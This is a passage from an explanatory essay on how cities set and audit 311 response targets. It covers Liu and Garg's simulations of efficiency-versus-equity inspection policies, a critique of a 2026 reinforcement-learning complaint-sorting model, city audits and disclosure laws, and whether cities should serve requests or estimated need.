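The targets don't always put the most urgent problems first. New York's parks department promises to respond to illegal tree damage within 8 days and to hazards within 14, although hazards are more dangerous and inspectors usually reach them sooner. Outsiders also have trouble checking the targets. Liu and Garg write that request records include due dates, but Tussey and Yan found the due date blank in 99.6% of the records. Apparently only the sanitation department uses that field.

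Cities often base targets on past performance, which makes them achievable but also locks in any past unfairness. Liu and Garg started instead from the city's goals. They simulated different ways of dividing inspectors between boroughs and prioritizing types of tree problem, then worked out which targets each policy could meet. The simulation replayed 75,076 inspection requests from 2019, with as many inspections each day as the city made.

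They scored each policy in two ways, using the cost formula above with weights for urgency. Efficiency loss is the total cost across all requests. Equity loss is the gap between the highest and lowest borough costs for each type of problem, added up across all types. The table compares three policies with the city's actual performance, which scores 1.

| Policy | Efficiency loss | Equity loss |
|---|---|---|
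| Most efficient | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Balanced | 0.808 | 0.447 |
| Most equitable | 0.902 | 0.426 |

The most equitable policy has 48.3% less inequality than the most efficient one but is 12.8% less efficient. The balanced policy has 46% less inequality and is only 1% less efficient. All three policies beat what the city did, because a long queue in one borough adds to both the citywide total and the gap between boroughs.

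The trade-off is larger when boroughs have very different problems and the city has few inspectors to spare. It shrank substantially when the simulation included 25% more inspections. Letting inspectors work anywhere in the city improved efficiency by another 5.1%, a modest gain given that the simulation ignored their travel time.

The exact figures are less certain than the general result. When Liu and Garg applied the policies to requests from 2021 and 2022, all three still beat the city's actual performance, but their ranking changed. In 2021, the policy designed to be most equitable was also the most efficient. All the gains are simulated, because no city has yet published results from using these policies.

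A more basic limitation is that these simulations measure the wait only from the first report. The most equitable policy reduces Queens' share of inspections from 39.6% to 35.4% and raises Brooklyn's from 29.5% to 34.2%. Yet the most dangerous tree problems in Queens took 14 days from damage to repair. A policy can therefore be fair to people who have already called while doing little for streets where nobody calls. Liu and Garg note that a city could add estimated reporting delays to equalise the whole wait.

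### A 2026 model for sorting complaints

Aldridge and colleagues cite this work in support of their system for sorting complaints to New York's buildings department. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a high score, and the score includes equal treatment of rich and poor areas. They report that the system treats these areas almost equally but handles 4–7% fewer complaints.

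There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. Their correction for underreporting adjusts in the wrong direction, as the earlier Eastside and Westside example showed. They also attribute the graph neural network and the 9.6 million complaints to the Bayesian flood model, but both come from a different study, by Balachandar and colleagues. And they say that equity requires only a modest loss of efficiency under Liu and Garg's theory, but the theory predicts a substantial loss if boroughs differ and inspectors are scarce.

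For elevator complaints, the department's existing rule scored better than the learned methods. For boilers, the best method caught 13,001 of 13,170 defects but flagged 59,439 records, so 78% of its alarms were false. That false alarm rate may be acceptable for a dangerous boiler if the city has enough inspectors.

One of the paper's proposals, useful with any model, is for the department to regularly choose some low-priority complaints at random and treat them as urgent. The results would show what the model misses among reported problems, but not among unreported ones.

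### What cities audit and disclose

City auditors mostly examine how 311 serves the people who contact it. The City of Dallas' *Audit of Dallas 311 Call Center Performance* (2025) checked how quickly agents answered the phone. The city's 2026 audit found that crews repaired 87% of routine potholes within three business days, short of the 98% target. The Denver auditor wrote in El Comercio de Colorado that 311 and its partner agencies still lacked a coordinated way to resolve requests, a problem the auditor's office had first identified more than a decade earlier.

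These audits are worthwhile, but a city could pass all of them even if most of its potholes went unreported. An auditor could fix much of this weakness in the audits by adding a few hundred random inspections to the usual review of records.

Poor data can also prevent auditors from measuring a service's performance. In 2023, the Chicago Office of Inspector General couldn't calculate how long the water department took to deal with sewer cave-ins because the records were inaccurate and inconsistent. Chicago's 311 has a unit whose duties include analysing departments' performance, but it has only two employees for more than 40 departments. The city has agreed to add a "duplicate" outcome for closed requests, which would make future audits easier.

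Disclosure rules are a separate check on algorithms. New York's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that materially affect the public, including access to city services. The city publishes these reports, which describe each tool's purpose and the data it uses. Residents can learn from them that an agency uses a model, but not whether the model finds problems in places where people rarely complain. To show that, the agency would also have to publish the results of random inspections.

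### Should cities serve requests or estimated need?

One argument for serving requests is that a request usually reflects a real problem that someone wants fixed, while an estimate of need may depend on assumptions that nobody has checked. Residents can also see whether the city answered their request, but they can't easily challenge a model that ranks their street 400th. And requests give people in neglected areas some power over the city's priorities. In Boston, less white streets did best where residents asked for repairs, so ignoring requests could take away one of the few tools those residents have.

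But people pay taxes for safe streets whether or not they call 311. A tenant who doesn't report a cold apartment for fear of the landlord hasn't chosen to live with it, and a visitor who trips on a broken sidewalk had no chance to report it first. Streets in whiter parts of Boston also improved without requests, so the city was not acting only on requests to begin with.

The better choice depends partly on how long it takes to find a problem. In the earlier example, A's 900 quiet blocks have 176 unreported potholes, so an inspector finds one about every five blocks. At 15 minutes a block, that takes about an hour and a quarter. In B, where 600 quiet blocks have 32 unreported potholes, finding one takes nearly five hours. A request needs almost no searching, which is a good reason to answer urgent ones first. But an hour and a quarter is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a dangerous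 pothole in A, and the city should set aside inspectors' time for it even while minor requests from B are waiting.

A city that already scores the condition of every street can plan major repairs from those scores and use requests to catch newer damage. It usually has no such scores for the insides of apartments, so it will have to rely more on requests there until it inspects some buildings at random.
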